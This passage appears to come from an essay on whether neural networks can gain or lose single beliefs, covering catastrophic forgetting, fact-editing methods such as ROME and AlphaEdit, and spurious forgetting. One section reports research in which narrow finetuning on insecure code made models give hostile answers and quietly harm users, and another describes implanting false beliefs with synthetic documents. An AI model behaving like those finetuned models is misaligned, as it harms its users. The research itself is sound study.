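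Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to each weight according to its importance to earlier tasks, on handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. When the penalty depended on each weight's importance, the network learned a long series of tasks with only modest growth in its errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

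Kirkpatrick and colleagues also applied the penalty to Atari video games, in sets of ten. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so a perfect total was 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the program never learned to play more than one game. With the penalty, it learned several, though it also had help from replaying recent experience from each game and keeping a small number of weights for each game alone.

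The two-weight network from the previous section stored fact 1 with the key (1, 0), so only its first weight mattered, and the importance values of the two weights are 1 and 0. The penalty therefore holds the first weight still and leaves the second free to change. Training on fact 2 moves the weights to (1, −2), which gets both facts exactly right.

Now turn both keys through 45 degrees, so that each fact uses both weights. Fact 1 depends on the two weights equally, and both importance values become ½. The springs are equally stiff, although some combined changes to the weights would leave fact 1 untouched and others would ruin it. The answers should be 1 and −1, and the penalty now forces a compromise:

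| Penalty strength *λ* | Answer to fact 1 | Answer to fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.04 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.20 |

A setting of the weights that stores both facts perfectly still exists, but elastic weight consolidation cannot reach it because its penalties protect each weight separately. Gradient projection would reach it because it protects directions in weight space. Elastic weight consolidation therefore works best when different items depend mostly on different weights.

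Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much their digit networks used separate weights for different tasks by comparing the importance values for pairs of tasks. Two very similar tasks depended on much the same weights throughout the network, while two very different tasks depended on largely different weights in the early layers but shared the layers nearest the output. The method therefore only partly divides the network between tasks, and they still share a good deal of it.

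As with gradient projection, the evidence concerns whole tasks and does not show whether any single belief would survive.

### Staying close to the old answers

Even a good measure of how far the important weights have moved is a mediocre predictor of forgetting. *RL's Razor* compared predictors in a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones after earlier training that included pictures of clothing. Change in the weights, adjusted for their importance to the old task, explained 58 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the unadjusted total change explained 34 per cent. Small changes sometimes did a lot of harm when larger ones did none. These results weaken the comparison of Networks A and B, which invites readers to infer a difference in stored beliefs from widespread differences in weights.

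The best predictor was how much the network's answers changed on the *new* task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ_y π₀(*y*) log [π₀(*y*) / π(*y*)]

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability the original network gave to answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after training. The experimenters average the result over the new task's questions. This average accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the digit network and 71 per cent in language models. Nobody has yet explained why a large shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

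This pattern explains a difference between two common ways to further train a language model. In supervised finetuning, the model trains on correct answers that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* used both methods to train a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For the same progress on the new skill, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised finetuning, most sharply in mathematics.

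Song Lai and colleagues had reported the same difference in 2025 and attributed it to reinforcement learning making wrong answers less likely. But a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised finetuning. The difference seems to arise because reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already tends to give. A task like sorting digits into odd and even allows many correct solutions (the experimenters accepted any even digit as the label for an even one), and this kind of training settles on one near the model's old behaviour. When the experimenters worked out the nearest correct solution in advance and used it for supervised finetuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

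The method has a weakness when used to teach an isolated fact, because a model can't earn a reward for an answer it never gives. If the model never answers "in the refrigerator" when someone asks about Henry's keys, somebody has to supply that answer, which makes the training supervised. None of these experiments taught isolated facts one at a time.

### A few slots for each fact

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught isolated facts to a language model they had built. The model had 1.3 billion weights, and one of its layers was a memory of a million slots. An ordinary layer uses all its weights for every word or word fragment, but this one combines the contents of only the slots whose keys best match the current input, 32 in each of four groups.

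That alone did not prevent forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore update only the slots that a new fact uses heavily and other text seldom uses. They score each slot *i* by

score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σⱼ *c*(*j*)] × log [(*N* + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + 1)]

where *c*(*i*) counts how often the current batch of training text uses the slot, *N* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *n*ᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. *N* was 1,000 in the main experiments. A slot that appears in all 1,000 gets a score of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. One that appears in none has its share of the current use multiplied by about 6.9. The program updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and keeps the rest of the model fixed.

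They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Each training step used a batch of 64 paraphrases of a single fact, with no old examples mixed in. They then tested the model on other questions, from a collection called NaturalQuestions, and compared the method with full finetuning and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights:

| Method | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
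| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others, scoring above 0.7 out of 1. The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because the models answered few of the NaturalQuestions items correctly to begin with. The ordinary model apparently started at about 0.14 out of 1.

Of all these remedies, this one comes closest to atomistic learning, because the program trains on the new fact alone and keeps only a set of counts from earlier material. But how much the model forgets still depends on those counts. When Lin and colleagues took them from the trivia questions instead of ordinary text, the model forgot significantly more.

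*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to already pretrained models. It likewise reports that these models learned quickly with minimal forgetting, while fully finetuned models learned little and became much worse at school-level mathematics problems. It also tests another way to score the slots, which preserves more old knowledge when the new material gives only a weak signal.

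The 11 per cent fall is still unexplained, and it means the model did not meet the ideal of independent change. But the model learned a thousand facts one after another and kept most of its earlier abilities, which McCloskey and Cohen's network could not do with seventeen sums.

It is less clear whether this still counts as storage in shared weights. Lin and colleagues looked for the slots that the model used both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found between 100 and 500. The model could often answer correctly after training far fewer. For a question about how long a swimmer's ban had lasted, it used 477 slots in common but needed to update only 25. A fact is therefore spread over a small part of the memory, whereas in Collins and Quillian's semantic network it has a single place. Facts must also share slots, because without sharing, a million slots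 would hold only about 3,300 facts at 300 slots each, or 40,000 at 25 each. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's conditional applies to networks that store information in a "widely distributed" way, but they gave no figure for how widely it has to be distributed.

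## Adding or correcting one fact in a language model

Fact editing is more direct than training. The editor picks one fact, calculates how the weights in a particular part of the model would have to change to produce a different answer, and makes that change. If any method can add one belief to a network with shared weights without changing others, it should be one like this. Success would show that such a network can hold the new belief without other changes, but not that it would learn the belief that way through ordinary training.

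### Keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The language models they edited predict the next word of a text by passing every word through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part gathers information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part then works on each word separately. The feed-forward part has two tables of weights. The first turns the word's current state into a pattern of activations, and the second, *W*, turns that pattern into an output, which the layer adds to the word's state.

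ROME treats *W* as a memory. The pattern of activations is a key, *k*, and the output is the value stored under it, *v* = *Wk*. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key at the last word of the name identifies the building, and the value carries what the model has stored about it, such as its being in Seattle. Every key goes through the same *W*, so the facts have shared weights. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

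1. It runs the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of about 50 short random texts, records the key each time, and averages them to get *k*\*.
2. It searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's real output. The search also penalises values that change how the model would complete "Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating it as the same kind of thing. No weights have changed yet.
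3. It changes *W* so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*:

*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

*C* is a table, estimated from Wikipedia text, of how heavily ordinary text uses each direction that a key can point in. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

This is an error multiplied by an overlap, as in ordinary training, except that *C*⁻¹ makes overlap in heavily used directions count for less.

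In the network with two weights, the ordinary correction for fact 2 cut the answer to fact 1 from 1 to 0.04. Suppose ordinary text uses the first input heavily and the second hardly at all, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. ROME's formula then gives the weights (0.985, −1.989). With these weights, the answer to fact 2 is right and the answer to fact 1 falls only to 0.985. But the answer to the untaught item with the key (0.8, −0.6) rises from 0.8 to nearly 2, because its key makes more use of the second input.

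Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that they compiled for the purpose. Each comes with paraphrases and with questions about neighbours, which are similar subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay. An edit succeeds if the model now gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and a neighbour survives if the old answer is still the likelier of the two. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, over 7,500 statements edited one at a time:

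| Method | New answer preferred | Same, for paraphrases | Neighbours correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

As a test of changing one belief without disturbing others, this is a very good result. The target belief changed almost every time, and the score on the neighbours, which ought to be among the easiest beliefs to damage, fell by less than three points. That is a net loss, so somewhat more answers may have gone wrong while others came right, and the score misses any shift too small to reverse the order of the two answers. Still, finetuning on the same statements made the model get nearly half of the neighbours wrong that it had got right before.

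One of the edits changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Some methods other than ROME also changed the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine. ROME left Millikan in astronomy, where GPT-2 XL had wrongly placed him before the edit. However, text generated by the ROME-edited model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine. Someone who heard that Curie worked in medicine would have some reason to expect a medical discovery from him, but no reason to expect that one.

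### Directions that stored facts do not use

ROME discourages changes in heavily used directions but doesn't forbid them, so the damage builds up if an editor makes one change after another. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, forbid them, using the projection idea from continual learning. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a table *K*₀, find the directions that these keys leave unused, and build a projection *P* that removes everything else from a proposed change Δ. Then

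(*W* + Δ*P*) *K*₀ = *WK*₀

so every fact in the sample keeps its old value exactly, whatever Δ is. Two further terms keep the change small and protect facts from earlier edits. In the two-weight network, if we ignore those terms, this is the correction that protected fact 1.

In a real model the guarantee is only approximate. A key has far fewer than 100,000 entries, so if the sampled keys were spread across all directions, none would be free for an edit. AlphaEdit works because the keys are concentrated in some directions, and because it counts a direction as free if the sampled keys have only small components along it (an eigenvalue of at most 0.01). It protects only the sampled facts and facts whose keys are combinations of the sampled keys.

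Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, in batches of 100, and tested it after the last batch. MEMIT, listed in the table below, is a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers.

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, for paraphrases | Neighbours correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
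| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit does far better than its rivals, but the score for neighbouring subjects still fell by more than 21 points. Those subjects may not have been in the protected sample, and their keys presumably resemble those of the edited subjects. On a second set of questions, where the facts that should stay the same are less closely related to the edits, the score rose slightly, from 31.9 to 32.6. Meng and colleagues had already warned that those questions are a poor test for damage, because damage is most likely among related subjects.

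Each neighbour was tested after all 2,000 edits, so these figures don't show how much of the harm came from the neighbouring edit and how much from the other 1,999.

### Thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. They then kept going. For Llama 3 the results were:

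| Edits | New answer preferred | Same, for paraphrases | Neighbours correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

Each of these scores compares two answers, so random guessing would score 50. After 5,000 edits, all four models in this part of the study scored close to 50 in every column. They had lost both the facts the editor had inserted and the neighbouring facts the editor was trying to preserve.

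The partial recovery at 10,000 edits is odd. Another model, GPT-J, fell from 99.8 to 48.3 and then rose back to 97.8, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that was a real recovery or a fault in the testing. It's hard to see why 5,000 more edits would repair the damage from the first 5,000, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures in the middle row.

Performance declined more steadily on other tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, Llama 3 fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, when their editing scores were excellent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or the published code caused this. If the editing did, the standard scores miss a very large side effect, because they measure which of two answers is more probable and not whether the model can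 write a sensible paragraph.

AlphaEdit does not work on every model design. It did well on Qwen2.5, where the score for neighbouring facts fell only from 84.0 to 80.0, but it failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the word's state, which may be why a value calculated without allowing for the rescaling doesn't have the intended effect.

Two papers offer different explanations for the collapse. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the directions in which its weight tables amplify their input most, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, protecting those directions preserved much more of the models' ability. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that many shifts in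 the model's output probabilities, each too small to notice, add up to lost facts. An edit that makes "Paris" more likely, for example, also moves a little probability around among all the other words.

A collapse at 5,000 edits is evidence against the claim that a model can gain just one belief. If each edit changed only its target fact, the model could take any number of edits without collapsing, at least until its memory was full. People learn many more than 5,000 facts, usually without becoming incoherent.

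### Consequences that do not follow

An edit can also change too little. If Prince has a brother called Nicholas, then Nicholas has a brother called Prince. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of several thousand edits, with questions about what should follow from each and what should stay the same. They scored only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. In one of their examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Below are some of the kinds of question, with the percentage that GPT-2 XL got right after ROME edits:

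| What the question tests | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | 26.5 |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new sibling | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 |
| Combining it with a fact that leads to Prince | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 |
| A fact about Prince that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 |

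The models did much better when a question used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". Overall, average scores ranged from 38 to 66 per cent across models and editing methods. Well-known subjects were harder. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8 per cent of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because more depends on a fact about someone famous.

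The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against independent change. It covers facts that the model got right before the edit and that the edit gave no reason to change. After the edit, the model got more than six in ten of them wrong. This is consistent with the small loss among ROME's neighbours, because neighbours are *other* subjects. ROME's key depends on the subject's name, so every fact about Prince has much the same key, and the edit replaces the value stored under it. The model still gives the right name for his mother only if the new value happens to preserve that fact. The search for the new value protects only the way the model completes "Prince is a", so it is not surprising that many other facts are lost. ROME's edit is closer to changing everything the model has stored about Prince than to changing the single fact that he has a brother called Nicholas.

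Cohen and colleagues also sorted by hand 200 of GPT-2's failures after ROME edits. In 27 per cent the model gave its old answer, in 31 per cent it said something like "unknown", and in 42 per cent it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. In most of these failures, the model lost its old answer without getting the right new one, unlike the people who read about the warehouse fire, who accepted a correction but kept reasoning from the old story.

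The models *can* work out such consequences. Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and started the question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME. A model can combine a fact in its prompt with other facts, but it retrieves a fact written into its weights only when the input produces the right key. Meng and colleagues noticed that a ROME edit also works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" count as separate facts, so changing both takes two edits.

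More recent work has not settled how much better newer models do. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the hardest part of the test. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 of the edits on newer models, including some that fill in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. As before, each score covers only the edits that worked, so a method that fails on the difficult facts can score misleadingly well on the rest. Different edits also worked in different models, so the paper draws only limited conclusions from the comparison.

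*ChainEdit* also describes research that links an edit's wanted consequences to similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and the affected fact, and its unwanted consequences to similarity between the model's internal representations of them. The overlap formula would suggest this. An edit spreads to whatever resembles it inside the model, and that resemblance is only a rough guide to which facts follow from others.

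### One surprising text

Editing changes a model by hand, so we also need to know what ordinary training on a single text does. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught language models 1,320 short texts, each in a separate experiment. One text, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, ends with the claim that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. In each experiment, the text replaced one of the eight examples in the batch for 20 to 40 consecutive training steps, and the other seven were ordinary training material. This procedure is close to atomistic learning.

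After learning the hurricane text, a model said that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It gave the same colour to sand and to human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and score it by how much more likely the text's keyword has become in answers to other questions:

Priming = average of *P*(keyword after training) / *P*(keyword before training)

A ratio can exaggerate a change in probability. A word that goes from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand has become a hundred times more likely but still almost never appears, and the effect would be tiny by the measure of collateral change. The vermilion answers were not an artifact of the ratio, because they replaced answers to which the model had assigned high probability.

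Priming was much weaker, but still present, when the question was about another topic, such as countries or jobs. It also depended heavily on how surprising the text was. In three families of models, priming followed when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, with little priming above that threshold. A surprising text needs more correcting, so by the overlap formula it should disturb other answers more, but the formula doesn't explain why the threshold is about one in a thousand.

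The news about the keys is surprising in this way, because few people expect keys to be in a refrigerator. If Henry learned like these models, he might start to suggest the refrigerator when asked where he keeps his shoes.

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming by between 50 and 95 per cent while the model still learned the text. One adds wording that leads up to the surprising part. The other discards the *largest* weight changes from training and keeps the rest. If the model can learn a text about as well without most of the priming, then that priming came from the training method and was not an inevitable result of shared weights.

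### Where a model stores a fact and where an editor can change it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors representing "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from answering "Seattle". They then repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored from the clean run. If the model answered "Seattle" again, that state must have carried the information. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and ROME edits there worked well.

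Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the apparent evidence that the model stores facts in those layers by comparing tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in this model, edit success had a slightly negative correlation with the strength of the tracing result (−0.13), and in most layers the correlation was about zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

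The second of these figures is less striking than it looks, because there was very little variation for tracing to explain. ROME achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the greatest possible improvement in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. The more interesting finding is that an editor can change a fact in almost any layer. Hase and colleagues also found a near-zero correlation between tracing results and editing success with other methods. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, ignoring the tracing result and editing an early or middle layer still worked better.

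So whether a fact can be changed on its own is a different question from whether it is stored in its own place, in practice as well as in principle. A post office can redirect a letter at any sorting office along its route, even one that doesn't keep the address. A clean edit at layer 6 is likewise no evidence that the fact was stored there.

An edit is easier to find than an ordinary fact. ROME's change to *W* is always rank-one, meaning that it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to work out which layer someone has edited and what kind of relation they changed. Ramsey and colleagues complained that nobody could pick out the part of Network B that stored its extra proposition, but a fact added by ROME can be picked out. It may alter every weight in *W*, so it has no weights of its own, but anyone who knows the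 change can subtract it and get the old model back exactly. As far as anyone knows, facts that the model learned in pretraining can't be separated as cleanly.

### Beliefs implanted by documents

Another way to add a belief is to train the model on documents that take it for granted. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary that treated a false statement as true. The experimenters produced 10,000 such documents for each of 25 statements and trained a separate model on each set.

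Training on thousands of articles is far more teaching than telling a person a fact once. It also makes it harder to tell what the model has worked out for itself. Articles that assume a falsehood will mention many of its consequences, so the model may give the expected answer to a connected question because it read the answer. It would then make fewer errors on connected questions without reasoning any better from a new belief.

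The result is sturdy, though. The same paper also trained models to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. That worked better than telling an ordinary model to believe something, but the belief gave way under repeated pushback in conversation, while beliefs from the 10,000 documents held up better.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies how deeply models believe facts implanted in this way. When the experimenters asked the original Llama model how artificial the training documents looked, it rated those on most subjects as highly artificial, often nearly as much as documents that carried an explicit warning that they were synthetic. The training documents still changed the model's beliefs, whereas a person who could see that an article was made up would not normally take it as a reason to believe what it said.

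This complicates the measure of independent change, which takes the new information as given and depends on what else that information supports. If the documents are obviously fake, they support nothing, and even the implanted belief is a change without a reason. The fairest approach is to assume that the learner has accepted the statement, by whatever means, and count the side effects from there. It then seems reasonable that, as a side effect of training, the models rated documents on their own subject as more realistic than the original model did, since someone who had come to believe the story would do the same.

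### Narrow lessons with broad effects

The most striking side effects come from training on a narrow kind of behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to complete code insecurely, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which summarises this research, adds that such models can still refuse openly harmful requests, so the training did not simply remove their safeguards. Later experiments produced the same effect in several families of models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

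By the measure, this would be a very large collateral change, since insecure code gives nobody a reason to change their views about society. A defender of the models could say that the lesson was really about the assistant. Many examples of an assistant quietly harming its user are some evidence about what sort of assistant it is, and an assistant of that sort might well give nasty answers to other questions. I find this plausible as an account of how the effect spreads, but it explains the model's behaviour without justifying it.

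These experiments differ from the example of Henry and his keys because they use whole collections of examples and teach a way of behaving rather than a fact. They are relevant because they show that a small change to the weights can have very broad effects. According to the same summary, a single rank-one adapter is enough to produce the misalignment. A ROME edit has the same mathematical form but leaves most other subjects unchanged. The difference must lie in which inputs activate the change and how the rest of the network processes it.

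*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' internal activations before and after narrow training. The training shifted activations in similar directions on the training questions and on unrelated test questions, with moderate or high overlap. The trained models answered some questions much worse than others, and a model's activations on a question before this training could help predict how badly it would answer afterward.

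### Whether an edited answer is a belief

All of this bears on belief only if an edit changes a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places a network's standing beliefs in its weights, so a ROME edit, which changes weights, at least changes the right part of the network. To avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, he suggests speaking of generalised propositional attitudes, which include any state that represents the world as being some way. On this usage, even a thermostat has such an attitude when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees.

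An edited answer easily counts as a state of that kind. But if the standard for belief is so low that a thermostat meets it, we learn little about common sense by showing that a network can gain one such state alone, because common sense is concerned with beliefs like Henry's. His belief about the keys does more than let him complete a sentence. He goes to the kitchen because of it, uses it to answer "What's in the refrigerator?" as well as "Where are the keys?", and keeps it when someone asks whether he is sure.

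Chalmers also discusses radical interpretation, a programme due to Donald Davidson and David Lewis. The interpreter starts with no knowledge of what someone believes and works it out from their behaviour or, in Lewis's version, from all the physical facts about them. Suppose an interpreter tried this on a model that had been edited with ROME to put the Space Needle in Paris. The model answers "Paris" to almost any wording of the question, but it may still list the Space Needle among Seattle's landmarks, and it may have lost the ability to state other facts about the building. I think the interpreter would conclude that the edit had changed more than the response to one phrasing, but would hesitate to say that the model believes the Space Needle is in Paris. A model taught the claim through training on thousands of documents would be a better candidate for having the belief, because it maintains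 the claim when questioned.

Failing to draw consequences from a new fact doesn't by itself show that the edited model lacks the belief. The people in the warehouse experiment failed in the same way, and nobody doubts that they had beliefs about the fire. A stronger reason to doubt that the edit produced a belief is that it works in only one direction. A person who has just learned that Prince has a brother called Nicholas can also say who Nicholas's brother is, without being taught that separately.

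## Whether a lost answer is a lost belief

If a new answer is not always a new belief, a lost answer may not always be a lost belief. When Henry can't say where his car keys are, he may have forgotten for good. But the fact may still be in his memory, and he may recall it as soon as he sees the refrigerator. Or he may know perfectly well and not want to tell his teenage son. A network that fails a test could be in any of three similar states:

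| State | What the weights contain | What brings the answer back |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | No trace of the item | Only teaching it again |
| Unreachable | The item, but ordinary questions no longer lead to it | A different question, or training on other items |
| Suppressed | The item, and questions still lead to it, but something blocks the answer | Removing the block |

Experiments on catastrophic interference mostly count wrong answers, and a wrong answer looks the same in all three states.

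### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory by learning lists of nonsense syllables, proposed a more sensitive test in 1885. He relearned a list that he seemed to have forgotten and compared the effort with what it had cost him the first time:

Savings = (effort of first learning − effort of relearning) / effort of first learning

If nothing is left of the old learning, savings are zero.

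Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this test to the arithmetic network. After it had lost most of the ones, they trained it on a list of 15 ones and 15 threes. It had never practised the threes. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5 per cent to 86.3 per cent after three passes and 97.5 per cent after five, and the mean error after the fifth pass was 0.11.

The network took 15 passes to bring the error down to 0.144 when it first learned the ones, so savings measured in passes are at least (15 − 5)/15, or 67 per cent. But each pass through the mixed list contains 30 sums, compared with 16 in the original list. First learning therefore took 15 × 16 = 240 training steps and relearning took 5 × 30 = 150, so savings measured in steps are (240 − 150)/240, or about 38 per cent.

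Even that probably overstates how much the network remembered about the ones in particular. For the first five passes it did about as well on the threes, which were new to it, so most of the early improvement must have come from something the old and new sums had in common, such as the code for the answers. Over the first 25 passes, though, the network did clearly better on the ones. This wasn't because the threes were harder, since networks that trained on the mixed list from the start learned both kinds equally easily. A better measure would compare the relearning of old sums with the learning of new ones in the same network. For example, if the ones took 10 passes to reach a strict standard and the threes took 15, the savings specific to the ones would be 33 per cent.

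Savings soon became a common measure, and all three speakers at the 1993 workshop that French summarised used it. In *Connectionist Models of Discrimination Learning* (2001), Willson simulated tasks in which a learner responds to some combinations of cues but not others. She concluded that catastrophic forgetting may not matter much for this kind of learning once savings are taken into account.

Some losses are more complete, however. French's small network lost twelve patterns while learning two conflicting associations, and it relearned those patterns no faster than it had first learned them.

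### What a probe can find

Another way to look for surviving knowledge is to freeze the network's weights and train a new output layer, called a linear probe, on its internal activations. If the probe gives the right answers, the activations must still contain the information it needs.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used this method on image classifiers that had learned one group of categories and then another. In two of the network designs, a probe came within about one percentage point of the accuracy the network had before it forgot. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) reports a similar case where accuracy on the first task fell from 85 to 63 per cent, although the internal representations remained highly useful for that task.

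These results suggest that the networks forgot much less than their answers implied. But a probe may succeed because of something the network learned from other data. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) tested for this. The researchers trained one network on 19 groups of five image categories, one group after another, and trained other networks on the same sequence with one group left out. By the end, a probe could classify a group's images almost as well using a network that had never seen that group as using the network that had. The network trained on every group had apparently kept general knowledge about images that it could also learn from the other groups.

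Hess and colleagues also measure loss relative to what the network gained. Suppose a probe scores 50 per cent on a group before the network trains on it, 60 per cent just afterwards and 52 per cent later. The score has fallen by only 8 points, but that is 80 per cent of what the network gained from training on that group. By this measure, loss inside the network was about as catastrophic as loss in its answers, except for the first few groups.

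*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) finds a larger difference between the two kinds of loss. In its experiments, networks had to rehearse only a few old examples to preserve their internal representations, but many more to preserve their answers. Pretrained networks lost almost none of their internal representations. But the ability to tell cats from aeroplanes is not much like one of Henry's beliefs, because a network can learn much of it from pictures of other things. Arbitrary facts are a better test, since nobody can work out one stranger's birthday from another's.

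### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They first trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of these people. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, which required a new skill but no new facts. Finally, they taught it to answer questions about 20,000 people it had not seen before.

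Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 10 per cent. The whole stage took tens of thousands of steps, and it seemed implausible that the first 150 had destroyed so many facts. To check whether the facts were lost, Zheng and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training, retrained each copy briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The practice questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero.

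Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 per cent on this test, and the final model scored 96 per cent. Almost all the old facts were still in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and say the model had lost "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to the task.

If the test questions are representative, the remaining 4 per cent amounts to about 24,000 of the 600,000 old facts, lost while the model learned 120,000 new ones. Losing one old fact for every five new ones learned is far from catastrophic, but it is more than the model would lose if each fact changed independently.

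Without any protection, the model ended up answering 11 per cent of the old questions correctly. Elastic weight consolidation could raise this only to about 13 per cent without harming the new learning, and a form of gradient projection did no better. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised it to up to 44 per cent, and rehearsing a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77 per cent.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which old answers come back without rehearsal. They trained a model on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate lists of possible answers. They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from B's list. Accuracy on A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined again. When the new answers came from both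 lists, accuracy on A and B declined only slowly.

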